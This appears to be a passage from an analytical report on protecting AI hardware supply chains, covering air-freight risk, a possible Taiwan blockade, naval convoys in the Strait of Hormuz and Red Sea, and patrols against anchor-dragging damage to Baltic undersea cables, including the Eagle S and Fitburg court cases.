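Seals are cheap, but they help protect against sabotage because a broken one can reveal that someone has opened the trailer. A saboteur could damage the servers or hide something among them, then let the delivery continue. Data centre staff should therefore inspect any load with a broken seal before bringing it inside.

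A shipper's main protection against a state at war is to keep goods away from the fighting. An airline can fly around a war zone, and a buyer can choose an arrival airport further from the front. Goods are probably most exposed while they wait on the ground, since an airport warehouse can't move and may hold many companies' shipments.

### One large consignment or several small ones

A hypothetical company has to deliver $60 million of servers. It can send them all in one convoy, or in six consignments worth $10 million each on different days. Each trip has a 2% chance of ending in a total loss. An escort costs $10,000 per trip and halves that chance.

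| Plan | Expected loss | Chance of losing all $60 million | Chance of losing anything | Cost of escorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trip, no escort | $1.2 million | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Six trips, no escorts | $1.2 million | Almost zero | 11% | 0 |
| One trip with an escort | $0.6 million | 1% | 1% | $10,000 |
| Six trips, all with escorts | $0.6 million | Almost zero | 6% | $60,000 |
| Six trips, two with escorts | $1.0 million | Almost zero | 10% | $20,000 |

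Without escorts, the expected loss is the same for one trip as for six. With one trip, the company has a 1 in 50 chance of losing the whole $60 million load, but with six it would almost never lose more than $20 million. A small company that a $60 million loss would bankrupt should split the load. A very large one might prefer the single trip because a loss of any size is less likely.

Each extra trip needs its own escort. The company in the example can easily afford six escorts, but if only two trustworthy teams are available, splitting the shipment raises the expected loss from $0.6 million to $1.0 million. Splitting could still be worthwhile as insurance against a disaster.

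Insurance limits can also be a reason to split a shipment. Helix, an insurance scheme Overhaul helped to set up, covers losses of up to $75 million and tracks individual pallets. The largest theft Overhaul has recorded exceeded $100 million, so an owner insured through Helix would have had to bear part of that loss.

The calculation assumes that the trips are independent. If all six consignments go through the same dishonest carrier or wait in the same warehouse, the company could lose several to a single fraud or fire. The company also has to divide the equipment sensibly. If one consignment holds all the network switches, losing it would leave the servers in the other five unable to work together.

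### An interruption of Taiwan's exports

Cargo security would help little if China stopped Taiwan's trade. In a quarantine, China's coast guard or other authorities would decide which ships or aircraft could pass, and would call this law enforcement. In a blockade, its armed forces would cut off traffic, which is an act of war. Even without either, missile tests can effectively close airspace because airlines avoid the area. In August 2022, Chinese military exercises around Taiwan led airlines to cancel or divert flights for several days.

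Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's April exports soar almost 40% on AI boom* reports exports of $263 billion in the first four months of 2026, or about $2.2 billion a day. In 2021, air transport carried 47% of the value of Taiwan's imports and exports, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. If air transport now carries a similar share of exports, closing Taiwan's airspace would hold up about $1 billion of them a day. The real figure is probably higher, because exports of AI servers and chips have grown so much since 2021.

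If China imposed a quarantine on Taiwan that covered only ships, most chip exports could still leave by air. If it covered aircraft too, China could let food through and turn chips back, or require planes to land on the mainland for inspection. Few companies would risk sending restricted chips on those flights. If only the airspace were closed, chips could still leave by sea, but the journey would take weeks longer. A full blockade would stop both routes unless warships or military aircraft could keep one open, and in a war they would also be urgently needed for other missions.

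Even a short closure could cause a long delay. STAT Times' *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map* cites an August 2026 report from the freight company Dimerco that air capacity out of Taiwan was already tight. If flights are normally 95% full and stop for ten days, the airlines have a backlog of 9.5 days' capacity and only 5% spare each day to clear it. Clearing it would take 190 days without extra aircraft. AI chips would probably leave much sooner, because their owners can outbid the owners of cheaper goods.

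Protected flights out of Taiwan can carry only as many chips as the factories produce and the airport can handle. Suppose the factories make 100 pallets of chips a week, the airport can handle 80 and protected flights can carry 60. Adding flights would get more chips out, up to the airport's limit of 80 pallets. But if power cuts reduce production to ten pallets, only ten can leave, however many aircraft and escorts are available. Extra flights also wouldn't help if a missile closed the runway or staff couldn't safely get to the factory.

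A blockade could cause those power cuts by itself, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and can store only a few weeks' supply of natural gas. The packaging plants also need memory from South Korea, which normally comes by air but could come by ship if the sea were open. Fuel is much bulkier, and the power stations would need a steady flow of tankers, so escorting those tankers could help chip exports more than escorting the chips.

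Data centres abroad would keep running, and some builders would already have chips in warehouses or assembly plants. If it takes three months from a chip's sale to its first use, as Epoch AI assumes, the shortage might take weeks to reach data centres. It would also outlast the blockade, because a leading-edge wafer spends roughly three months in the factory and a sudden power failure can ruin those in production. If TSMC had to start again with blank wafers, the first processors would be ready about three months after the power returned, and they would still need packaging, assembly and air freight.

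Buyers can prepare for a blockade of Taiwan by keeping stocks of chips elsewhere, despite the cost. New factories abroad are a more lasting way to reduce dependence on Taiwan, but only if packaging moves too, because a blockade would also trap processors made in Arizona and sent to Taiwan for packaging.

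## Naval escort of merchant ships

Most finished chips travel by air, so warships can rarely protect them directly. Escort is more useful for the bulky goods that AI computing depends on, such as fuel for power stations, gases for chip factories, and transformers and generators for data centres. Warships can also protect the vessels that repair undersea cables.

Much of this trade passes through a few narrow waterways. Before the 2026 war, Qatar shipped about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, through the Strait of Hormuz between Iran and Oman. Roughly 30% of Taiwan's imported natural gas also came through the strait.

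If a ship carrying 12 large transformers for a gigawatt data-centre campus sinks, the owner loses $60 million, assuming each transformer costs $5 million. That is less than 0.2% of the cost of the campus, but replacing the transformers would take about two and a half years at the average American lead time.

### How a convoy protects ships

A convoy is a group of merchant ships sailing together under the protection of warships. In the open ocean, it is much harder to find than the same ships sailing alone. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, an American naval analysis of the Second World War, points out that a hundred lone ships give a submarine a hundred chances to sight one, while two convoys of fifty give it only two. A convoy is visible from further away, mainly because at least one ship is usually making smoke. The analysis estimates that the sighting distance grows with the cube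 root of the number of ships, *n*, which gives

**Sightings in convoy ÷ sightings when sailing alone = n^(1/3) ÷ n = n^(−2/3)**

With 64 ships in each convoy, submarines therefore make only a sixteenth as many sightings.

Escorts guard the edge of a convoy, so one large convoy needs fewer of them than several small ones, just as one large campus needs less fence. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) explains that a convoy with four times as many ships has only twice the perimeter. If five escorts guard 20 ships, ten can guard 80 ships with the same spacing, while four separate convoys of 20 would need 20 escorts.

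A submarine that gets past the escorts can sink only a few ships before it has to flee or reload, however large the convoy is. Suppose it has a 30% chance of finding each convoy, whatever its size, and sinks two ships from any convoy it finds. Four convoys of 20 ships would lose 4 × 0.3 × 2 = 2.4 ships on average, and one convoy of 80 would lose 0.6.

Convoys worked well in the First World War. German submarines sank 25 of the 20,000 Allied ships that sailed in convoy in the Atlantic and British waters between August and October 1918, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Capros not convoy counterattack and destroy* (1956).

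### Blackett's case for larger convoys

In 1942 the British Admiralty still believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones, and it banned convoys of more than 60 ships. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who directed the navy's operational research (the use of scientific methods to improve military decisions), compared losses over the previous two years:

| Convoys | Average size | Ships lost | Average loss per convoy |
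|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 40 ships | 32 | 2.5% | 0.8 ships |
| Larger than 40 ships | 54 | 1.1% | 0.6 ships |

The sizes and percentages come from an account by Blackett quoted on Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Multiplying them gives the last column. A ship in a large convoy was less than half as likely to sink as one in a small convoy.

The American analysis partly rules out safer routes or sailing times as the reason large convoys did better, because it covered 114 convoys that crossed the same dangerous part of the western Atlantic. Convoys of 10–29, 30–49 and 50–69 ships each lost about one ship on average, with similar numbers of escorts. The sample of 160 sinkings is fairly small, but it supports Blackett's conclusion.

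According to a Naval Submarine League review of a book about Blackett, he found the pattern in the statistics before another analyst worked out the perimeter explanation. Blackett is therefore unlikely to have picked his figures to suit a theory. The navy changed its orders in spring 1943, after weeks of argument, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic.

More escorts and air cover reduced losses further. In the American analysis, each U-boat in an attacking pack sank an average of 0.88 ships when the convoy had one to four escorts, but 0.34 when it had ten to fifteen. U-boats in contact with a convoy torpedoed 1.75 ships a day when it had no air cover and 0.60 when it did.

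Convoys also slow trade down, because ships wait in port for the group to form and then sail at the speed of the slowest. American coastal ships in convoy carried only 69% of the cargo they could have carried alone, according to the analysis. Even with monthly losses at sea of 4% in convoy and 20% outside it, convoyed ships would need six or seven months to deliver more in total than ships sailing alone. This calculation treats all cargo alike, but the owner of a transformer that takes years to replace has good reason to prefer a convoy even in a war shorter than that.

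### Why a narrow strait is harder

An attacker on the shore of a strait doesn't have to search for ships. The Strait of Hormuz is about 21 nautical miles (39 kilometres) wide at its narrowest, so an attacker there can find a convoy as easily as a single ship. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres per hour could cross it in under three minutes.

Missiles and drones also fly over the ring of escorts that would stop a submarine. If an attacker launches 40 drones at shipping in a day and the defenders stop 80% of them, eight get through whether the merchant ships sail in one group or four. Grouping still helps if it brings the warships close enough together to stop a larger share.

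A large convoy can make the attacker's job easier. Two wartime British studies examined a tactic in which U-boats would stay outside the escorts and fire long-range torpedoes into the mass of ships. Lloyd and colleagues simulated it and found that it would have greatly increased the U-boats' success against large convoys. The Germans never adopted the tactic, but a barrage of drones from the shore works in much the same way.

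Mines endanger both merchant ships and warships. Specialised vessels, helicopters or underwater drones have to search the route and destroy each mine, which is slow and nearly impossible under fire. A convoy helps because all its ships can follow the same cleared lane.

### Three escort campaigns

Three campaigns since 1987 have tested escort in narrow waters:

| | Earnest Will, 1987–88 | Red Sea, since late 2023 | Hormuz, 2026 |
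|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Warships beside small convoys; about 30 American warships in the region at the peak | Patrols, plus close escort by a few warships | Destroyers for about two days in May, then mainly aircraft, drones and route advice |
| Ships protected | More than 100 convoys, mainly for 11 Kuwaiti tankers | Several hundred ships under close EU escort by early 2025 | Over 4,000 crossings by 30 November, according to the US military |
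| Attacks | About 90 by Iran in 1987, mostly on ships without American escort | More than 100 ships by the end of 2024 | 141 incidents across the Middle East by 23 November |
| Losses | One escorted tanker damaged | Four ships sunk, one seized, at least eight sailors killed | 25 sailors killed across the Middle East |
| Commercial traffic | Never stopped | Still about half its earlier level in late 2025 | About a quarter of its 2025 level in late November |

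Operation Earnest Will took place during the Iran-Iraq War, when both sides were attacking tankers. The United States put Kuwaiti tankers under its own flag so that its navy could protect them. On 24 July 1987, during the first convoy, the supertanker Bridgeton hit an Iranian mine. Nobody died, and the ship reached Kuwait. The warships followed it for the rest of the trip because its huge hull was more likely than theirs to survive another mine.

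The US Navy had sent no minesweepers with that convoy. It then brought in minesweepers and helicopters, and several European navies sent minehunters. In September American helicopters caught an Iranian ship laying mines, and US forces captured it. After a mine nearly sank an American frigate in April 1988, the United States destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and sank or crippled several Iranian vessels in one day.

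Earnest Will protected its own convoys well, but Iran's attacks on shipping roughly doubled between 1986 and 1987, and most were on ships outside the convoys. In July 1988, during the operation, an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people.

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. The United States launched a naval protection mission that December, and the European Union launched another in February 2024. The missions shot down many drones and missiles but had too few warships to escort every merchant ship. The Houthis sank two unescorted ships in July 2025. By then, most large container lines were sailing around Africa, which typically adds ten days or more to a voyage between Asia and Europe.

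### What the United States provided in Hormuz

Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed to "hostile" shipping on 28 February 2026 and mined the main lanes, which forced ships onto routes close to the Iranian or Omani coast. gCaptain's *U.S. Launches ‘Project Freedom’ to Escort Ships Out of Hormuz* describes the first American attempt at escort. On 4 May US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, committed guided-missile destroyers, over 100 aircraft and about 15,000 personnel. It reported that two American-flagged merchant ships had got through. The United States paused the operation on 6 May.

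Bloomberg's *U.S. Looks to Unblock Hormuz With Quiet Version of Project Freedom* (2026) reports that the armed forces then tried less public methods. The Maritime Executive's *Braving the Dangers in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that CENTCOM advised shipowners on safe routes and watched from the air as ships hugged the Omani coast. Attack helicopters could shoot down drones at short range. None of this required crewed vessels in the strait, and CENTCOM denied that it had resumed escorts. Only about four ships a day were using the route then.

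By 25 October, CENTCOM said that more than 3,000 commercial ships had crossed "with support" from its forces over six months, according to Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Commander Visits Strait of Hormuz during Milestone Week* (2026). By 30 November the total was over 4,000, according to JNS's *US forces thwart Iranian mine-laying attempt in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Neither statement gives the number of ships that had a warship beside them. News reports often call these crossings escorts, as *40 ships* (Hilotin, 2026) does for a group that carried 18 million barrels of oil. The official evidence supports a narrower description, of a protected route with air cover and only a brief period of close escort by warships in May. Warships may have come closer at times without CENTCOM announcing it.

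Four thousand crossings is far below normal traffic, which would have been almost 30,000 between May and November. The Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises merchant ships, counted 38 American-assisted crossings a day between 19 and 21 November, compared with a total of about 138 a day in 2025, according to Schuler's *Four More Ships Attacked as Iran Widens Hormuz Crackdown to Tugboats* (2026). Over the next four days the average fell to 32, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026).

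IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites a website that puts traffic through the strait at only 6% of normal. That figure is probably much too low, because the website counts only ships with their tracking systems on, and many tankers on the American-backed route switch theirs off.

Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz increased even as more ships crossed it. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level since Iran war* (2026) reports that a British naval reporting centre received 53 incident reports between March and September, 31 in October and about 19 in the first 18 days of November. Most of the ships attacked were close to the Omani coast, on or near the route the United States was protecting.

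CENTCOM says that over 95% of ships have sailed through safely in recent months, which is plausible. In the week from 16 to 22 November, attackers hit ten tankers in the strait. The naval centre's daily averages imply about 227 assisted crossings that week. Even if all ten tankers were using the American scheme, only roughly 4% of assisted crossings ended in a hit. The rate for all of November was probably closer to 2%.

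A tanker that crosses twice a month, with a 2% risk of being hit on each crossing, has a 38% chance of at least one hit in a year (1 − 0.98^24). At 5% per crossing, the chance would be 71%. CENTCOM and a cautious shipowner can therefore agree on the figures and still disagree about whether the strait is safe.

Iran has also made it harder to rescue damaged ships. At least six ships were struck at least twice in October and November, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Some people in the industry think Iran hits ships repeatedly to obstruct rescues, while others think it may simply have few ships to choose from. Schuler reports that Iran has put 26 tugboats on its list of vessels that break its rules, which supports the first explanation because a disabled ship needs a tug.

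### What escort needs to succeed

These campaigns suggest five conditions for successful escort, although three cases can't show how much each one matters:

| Condition | Earnest Will | Red Sea | Hormuz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough escorts | Yes, for selected ships | No | Not for normal traffic |
| Mine clearance | Late, then mostly adequate | Hardly tested | Yes, according to CENTCOM |
| Action against launch sites | Limited, but enough | Extensive, but not enough | Extensive, but not enough so far |
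| Insurable risk | Yes | Yes, but many owners preferred the detour | For some owners |
| Attacker avoids fighting the escorting state | Mostly | No, until May 2025 | No |

Suppose a convoy of ten merchant ships needs three warships, and each group of three warships can escort two convoys a day. Escorting 138 merchant ships a day would then take 14 convoys and 21 warships. Navies usually need about three warships to keep one on station, because the others are in maintenance, in training or in transit, so the full requirement would be about 63.

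The United States has 82 cruisers and destroyers suitable for escort, according to the Danish security analyst Hans Tino Hansen in Verkkouutiset's *Saattueet eivät ratkaise Hormuzinsalmen kriisiä*. Escorting all normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz would occupy about three-quarters of them. In 1988 the country had 214 suitable warships, including 107 frigates, but protected only selected merchant ships.

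Governments choose whose ships to protect. Project Freedom began with American-flagged vessels, and Kuwait got American escorts for its tankers by switching them to the American flag. A company shipping transformers through a dangerous strait might improve its chances of getting an escort by choosing a ship that flies the flag of a country with naval forces there.

**Mine clearance.** The Bridgeton showed that convoys need a lane cleared of mines. CENTCOM says it has cleared the main lanes in Hormuz, and that on 29 November an American aircraft destroyed an Iranian sea drone before it could lay more mines. Iran claims that several tankers have hit mines shortly before or since then, but no authority has confirmed this. The confirmed attacks in late November involved projectiles, so ships are still in danger even where the mines have been cleared.

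**Action against launch sites.** A navy that only shoots down incoming weapons leaves the attacker free to launch more. During Earnest Will, American attacks on a few platforms and ships were enough, because Iran was not making an all-out effort to close the Gulf. The United States and Britain began bombing Houthi launch sites in January 2024, and a heavier American campaign followed in March 2025. The Houthis agreed that May to stop attacking American ships, but sank two non-American ships in July.

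American forces have attacked coastal radars, a communications tower and mine-laying equipment near Hormuz. Schuler (2026), in *Iranian Missile Attacks Hit Three More Tankers as U.S. Expands Strikes*, reported a wider round of American strikes in July, but attacks on ships peaked in October and November. Iran can move small launchers and hide them along a long coast. Jennifer Parker, a former Australian naval officer, told Verkkouutiset that dealing with launch sites as they appear would require strikes on the mainland and possibly marines, and would clearly risk escalation.

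**Insurable risk.** Escort brings traffic back only if owners can afford to sail and crews agree to go. If a supertanker worth $100 million has a 4% chance of being hit on each crossing, and a hit does damage worth a quarter of its value, an insurer would need at least 0.04 × 0.25 × $100 million = $1 million per crossing to break even. That is only 50 cents a barrel for a cargo of two million barrels of oil.

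At the same rate, insuring a $40 million ship carrying $60 million of transformers would also cost $1 million, or less than 2% of the value of its cargo. Insurance would pay for replacement transformers but wouldn't speed up their delivery or protect the crew. In July, after five ships were attacked in about a week, shipping companies were avoiding the American-guided route, according to MarineLink's *Shipping Companies Turn Down US-Guided Military Transit Through Hormuz* (2026).

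Owners also compare the risk with that of other routes. A container ship can avoid the Red Sea by sailing around Africa, so escort has to make the short route more attractive than a safe detour. A tanker loading inside the Gulf can leave by sea only through Hormuz, which may explain why owners accept more danger there. Transformers for Abu Dhabi could land on the UAE's east coast, outside the strait, and continue by road. That coast is not entirely safe either. On 22 November a projectile set fire to a bulk carrier anchored off Khor Fakkan.

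In 1987 Iran was already fighting Iraq and had strong reasons to avoid war with the United States, which was escorting merchant ships. Iran mostly attacked ships without American protection, although its mines also endangered the convoys. The Houthis were much less cautious and fired directly at American warships for over a year.

Iran and the United States were already at war when the first escorted ship sailed in 2026, so escorts could no longer deter attacks by making Iran fear starting a war. Sina Toossi of the Center for International Policy, an American think tank, told ABC News that Iran wants to create enough economic pressure to force Washington to negotiate. If he is right, each tanker that gets through gives Iran another reason to attack the route.

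## Guarding undersea cables

Warships can escort a group of tankers, but an undersea cable is harder to guard because it may be thousands of kilometres long. Nautical charts show its fixed route so that fishing crews and ships' officers can avoid it. A saboteur can read the same charts, but keeping the route secret would probably cause more breaks than it prevented, because most breaks are accidents.

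The industry usually counts 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide. *Защита подводной инфраструктуры в Европе*, an article on the Russian defence site VPK.name, cites a RAND study that attributes about 40% of known disruptions to fishing and another 15% to natural causes such as storms. Ships' anchors cause many of the rest.

In shallow water, companies armour cables and often bury them about a metre deep. Burial protects fairly well against fishing gear but less well against large ships' anchors, which can weigh more than ten tonnes.

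Undersea cables are harder to guard than data centres, where a guard can stop anyone who climbs the fence. Ships have a right to sail over cables, and from a distance a ship dragging its anchor looks much like any other.

### How much cable a patrol can protect

One coast guard officer with a radio can protect a long stretch of cable if a crew has lost its anchor by mistake and answers honestly. Patrol ships matter most when the crew doesn't answer or lies.

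Suppose an invented cable is 400 kilometres long. A merchant ship's anchor drops 27 kilometres away, and the ship drags it towards the cable at 18 kilometres per hour, so it arrives in 90 minutes. Nobody notices anything odd until the ship is nine kilometres from the cable, which leaves 30 minutes. A patrol ship on the cable's route needs 15 of those minutes to get permission and make the merchant ship stop. It can spend the other 15 travelling, and at 40 kilometres per hour it covers 10 kilometres. It can therefore protect 10 kilometres of cable on either side of it:

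**Length protected = 2 × patrol speed × (warning time − time to decide and stop the ship)**

| Patrol and first sign of trouble | Warning | Time to decide and stop the ship | Length protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol ship; the cable fails | None | 15 min | None |
| Patrol ship; lookout notices at 9 km | 30 min | 15 min | 20 km |
| Patrol ship; software notices the ship slow down at 27 km | 90 min | 15 min | 100 km |
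| Helicopter at 240 km/h; lookout notices at 9 km | 30 min | 25 min | 40 km |
| Helicopter at 240 km/h; software notices at 27 km | 90 min | 25 min | 520 km |

The navy would need 20 patrol ships at sea to protect the whole cable without the software, or four with it. If it takes three ships to keep one on station, the total fleet would be about 60 ships without the software and 12 with it. One helicopter with early warning could protect the whole cable alone while it had fuel and the weather was good.

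None of these patrols would help against a crew that deliberately dropped its anchor 500 metres from the cable, because the ship would drag the anchor to the cable in under two minutes.

When a ship drags its anchor across several cables, patrols have a better chance of saving the later ones than the first. On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor through the Gulf of Finland. According to the charges in the Helsinki District Court's *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), the ship damaged a power cable at 12:26 pm and four telecommunications cables between 6:04 and 6:44 pm. A boarding team that stopped the ship an hour after the first break would have saved the other four cables with more than four and a half hours to spare.

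### Tracking, sensors, drones and boarding

Most large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Software can compare these signals with the positions of cables and raise an alarm when a ship slows or changes course for no obvious reason. The Eagle S lost a lot of speed when its anchor fell, although its officers said they had thought an engine fault was the cause.

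The drawback is false alarms. If 100 ships cross the invented cable every day and the software flags 2% of them, the coast guard gets 730 alarms a year, perhaps one for a dragging anchor. A crew intent on sabotage can also switch off AIS. Coastal radar and satellites can still find the ship, but satellites may pass overhead only a few times a day.

A cable can act as its own sensor. The operator sends laser pulses down a fibre and measures the light that scatters back, which changes slightly when something shakes the cable. This can reveal an anchor scraping the seabed nearby before it hits the cable. The method usually works only for the first hundred kilometres or so from shore, because light returning from farther away is too faint.

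Surface drones can watch an area for weeks at much lower cost than a frigate, but they can't make a crew raise its anchor. Underwater drones are too slow to intercept a ship. They are more useful after an incident, for inspecting the cable and following drag marks along the seabed, which can become evidence in court.

Boarding is the only one of these measures that reliably stops an uncooperative ship. It requires trained officers, usually a helicopter, and a legal basis. The operation against the Eagle S and the early investigation cost the Finnish police about €1.39 million in extra spending, according to LB.ua's *Yle* (2026), which relays a report by the Finnish broadcaster. About 80% of that went on overtime and similar pay because the operation took place at Christmas. The owners of the damaged power cable put its repair at €55 million, so a boarding that prevents damage to even one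 such cable saves far more than it costs.

### The Fitburg

The cargo ship Fitburg left St Petersburg for Haifa, Israel, on 30 December 2025 under the flag of St Vincent and the Grenadines. Its 14 crew members came from Russia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. The anchor was up when the ship sailed and its locking mechanism worked, but the Helsinki District Court later found that somebody had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters.

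On 31 December the Fitburg dragged its anchor chain and the anchor's shank (its central shaft) along about 130 kilometres of seabed outside Finnish territorial waters, crossing nine telecommunications and power cables and a gas pipeline. It damaged two telecommunications cables, one owned by Elisa and the other by Arelion, according to PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage*. The court attributed the survival of the other seven cables to chance. A bare shank probably digs into the seabed less than a whole anchor does, which may help to explain why they survived.

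Finnish authorities called the ship, but it kept dragging its anchor for about two more hours. They then seized it with a patrol ship and a helicopter and took it to a port west of Helsinki. Inspectors found no serious technical faults, LB.ua reports. Customs officers concluded that its cargo of steel fell under sanctions on Russia, but they opened no criminal case, because the steel had entered Finnish waters only on the authorities' orders.

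On 5 November 2026 the court convicted the Russian captain and the Azerbaijani boatswain, who is in charge of work on deck, of aggravated sabotage. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. They must jointly pay about €1.9 million in compensation, and the captain must pay about €85,000 more, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). Both men deny wrongdoing. The verdict can be appealed, and the captain's lawyer said he would do so.

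The Helsinki Times reports that prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain had helped lower it. The court convicted them because it found that they knew the anchor was dragging and let the ship carry on. The verdict therefore does not establish who lowered the anchor or why. It is evidence of a deliberate crime on board, but not of an order from the Russian government.

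### The Eagle S and the law of the sea

The same court had reached a very different result a year earlier:

| | Eagle S | Fitburg |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Flag | Cook Islands | St Vincent and the Grenadines |
| Distance dragged | About 90 km | About 130 km |
| Damage | One power cable, four telecommunications cables | Two telecommunications cables |
| How the anchor came down | Worn securing gear failed | Somebody lowered it |
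| After the first radio call | Officers said both anchors were up; dragging continued for over three hours | Dragging continued for about two hours |
| Position in early November 2026 | Dismissed in 2025, revived on appeal, Supreme Court yet to decide whether to hear it | Two convictions, open to appeal |

Both cases depend on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). A country controls its territorial sea, which reaches up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast, and can generally prosecute people who damage cables there. Its exclusive economic zone extends from there to as far as 200 nautical miles from the coast. The country owns the fish and minerals in this zone, but foreign ships may sail through it almost as freely as on the high seas. Both ships caused the damage in exclusive economic zones.

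In October 2025 the District Court dismissed the case against the captain and two other officers under Article 97 of the convention. After a collision or "any other incident of navigation", that article allows only the ship's flag state or the accused person's home country to prosecute. The court held that a lost anchor was such an incident, and noted that prosecutors had not accused the officers of meaning to cut cables. It also cited Article 113, which requires each state to punish cable damage by its own ships and citizens. The court did not rely on Article 92, which gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over a ship, because it decided that this did not cover the people on board.

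The backup connections also weakened the prosecution's case. Elisa rerouted its traffic and customers hardly noticed, and the Finnish grid coped without the power cable. The court therefore concluded that the danger to Finland was too small to count as criminal mischief, the main charge.

Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, warned that the ruling would let ships break cables without consequences if their flag state didn't care. The Helsinki Court of Appeal mostly overturned the ruling on 27 August 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026). The appeal judges accepted that the anchor might have fallen by accident, in which case Finland could not have prosecuted the fall itself. But the officers then sailed on after telling the authorities that both anchors were up, according to Martin's *Finland appeals court revives case against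 Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (2026). The court considered what followed to be no longer an accident.

If the Supreme Court lets this reasoning stand, a quick radio call has a legal use even when no patrol is close enough to stop the ship, because a crew that the coast guard has told to check its anchor can hardly claim that any cable it breaks afterwards was an accident.

Bringing the officers to court may be harder. All three left Finland after the District Court lifted their travel ban in September 2025, at the end of the trial. The power cable's owners want about €105 million from them for repairs and lost income, which the officers probably don't have.

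A state that boards a foreign ship without good legal grounds can also lose in court. In 2026 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled against Equatorial Guinea, which had forced a foreign ship to change course in the economic zone of its neighbour São Tomé and Príncipe. Maritime Professional's *ITLOS Ruling* reports that the judges unanimously found a breach of freedom of navigation. That ship had not broken a cable, so the ruling doesn't settle what Finland may do. But it gives a coast guard reason to persuade a suspect ship to enter territorial waters before boarding it, as Finland did with the Eagle S, although lawyers for that ship's officers argued that it had been forced in.

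### Accident or sabotage

European governments disagree about how many of the Baltic breaks were deliberate. Officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told Martin's publication that their governments were increasingly confident the breaks were accidents rather than Kremlin sabotage.

The security analyst Marianna Satta takes the opposite view in a report for the Atlas Institute for International Affairs, which RTVI's *Якорем по кабелю* summarises. She counts eleven damaged cables since October 2023 and blames Russia's shadow fleet, the ageing, obscurely owned tankers and cargo ships that carry its sanctioned exports. She points out that some ships dragged their anchors for hundreds of kilometres, much further than is typical in accidents.

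A long anchor drag is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems. A crew that hasn't noticed that its anchor has dropped has no reason to stop, so an accidental drag can be very long. The Eagle S dragged its anchor for 90 kilometres after what the District Court considered a mechanical failure. Many ships in the shadow fleet are badly maintained and have poorly supervised crews, which also makes them more likely to drop an anchor by accident.

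The number of breaks in such a short time is harder to dismiss, and the Fitburg's anchor gear worked. Russia also appears to be preparing for attacks that need no anchor. *NATO Allies Foil Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Plot* (McFarlane and Slattery, 2026) reports that NATO allies caught Russian submarines training for cable sabotage near Svalbard in the Arctic that spring. The training shows that Russia wants to be able to cut cables, but it does not show that Russia caused the earlier breaks.

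The most likely explanation for the cable damage is a mixture of accidents, recklessness and perhaps a few deliberate attacks. Deniable attacks are meant to look like accidents, so investigators may never be able to determine the cause of every case. Patrols are still useful, because a dragging anchor does the same damage whether or not it is deliberate.

### What Baltic Sentry has achieved

NATO launched Baltic Sentry in January 2025, three weeks after the Eagle S broke the five cables. The mission uses frigates, aircraft and naval drones to watch ships near cables and pipelines. In June 2026 a spokesman for NATO's maritime command said that allies had cut their response time to suspicious incidents from 17 hours to one since late 2025. He also said that NATO had recorded no significant case of sabotage between January 2025 and January 2026, according to European Pravda's *У НАТО кажуть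 про різке скорочення часу реакції* (2026).

The Fitburg damaged two cables during that period. The spokesman spoke five months before the verdict, so NATO may not have considered the case deliberate, or may not have considered the damage significant. His figures for response time are also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a response. Finland radioed the Eagle S about three hours after the first break, well under 17 hours, but the call did not stop it.

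Publicly reported cases in which investigators linked the damage to a ship allow a rough comparison:

| Period | Cases | Cables damaged |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to mid-January 2025 | 3 (October 2023, November 2024, December 2024) | 9, plus a gas pipeline |
| Mid-January 2025 to January 2026 | 2 (January 2025, December 2025) | 3 |

15min's Lithuanian article *NATO operacija „Baltic Sentry“* gives a different count, of about ten cases of sabotage against undersea infrastructure since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Swedish prosecutors, however, concluded that the cable break in January 2025 was an accident.

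The fall from nine broken cables to three depends heavily on luck. If the Fitburg had broken all nine cables it crossed, the total for the second period would have been ten.

The number of cases is even weaker evidence of whether the patrols worked. Three cases in 15 months is a rate of 2.4 a year, and two cases occurred in the following year. Assuming that cases occur independently, the chance of exactly two would be about 26% if the patrols had no effect and about 22% if they halved the rate. These chances are so close that the count gives almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

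It would take years to find out whether the patrols work. Over five years, we would expect 12 cases if they did nothing and six if they halved the rate. Anyone who called the patrols a success at eight cases or fewer, and a failure above that, would still be wrong about 15% of the time in either situation. By then, Russia's aims, the number of shadow-fleet ships and the courts' treatment of captains would probably all have changed too.

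Even a clear fall in cable damage would not prove that NATO had deterred anyone. After two ships were seized, shipowners may have told their crews to check their anchors more carefully, which would prevent accidents rather than sabotage.

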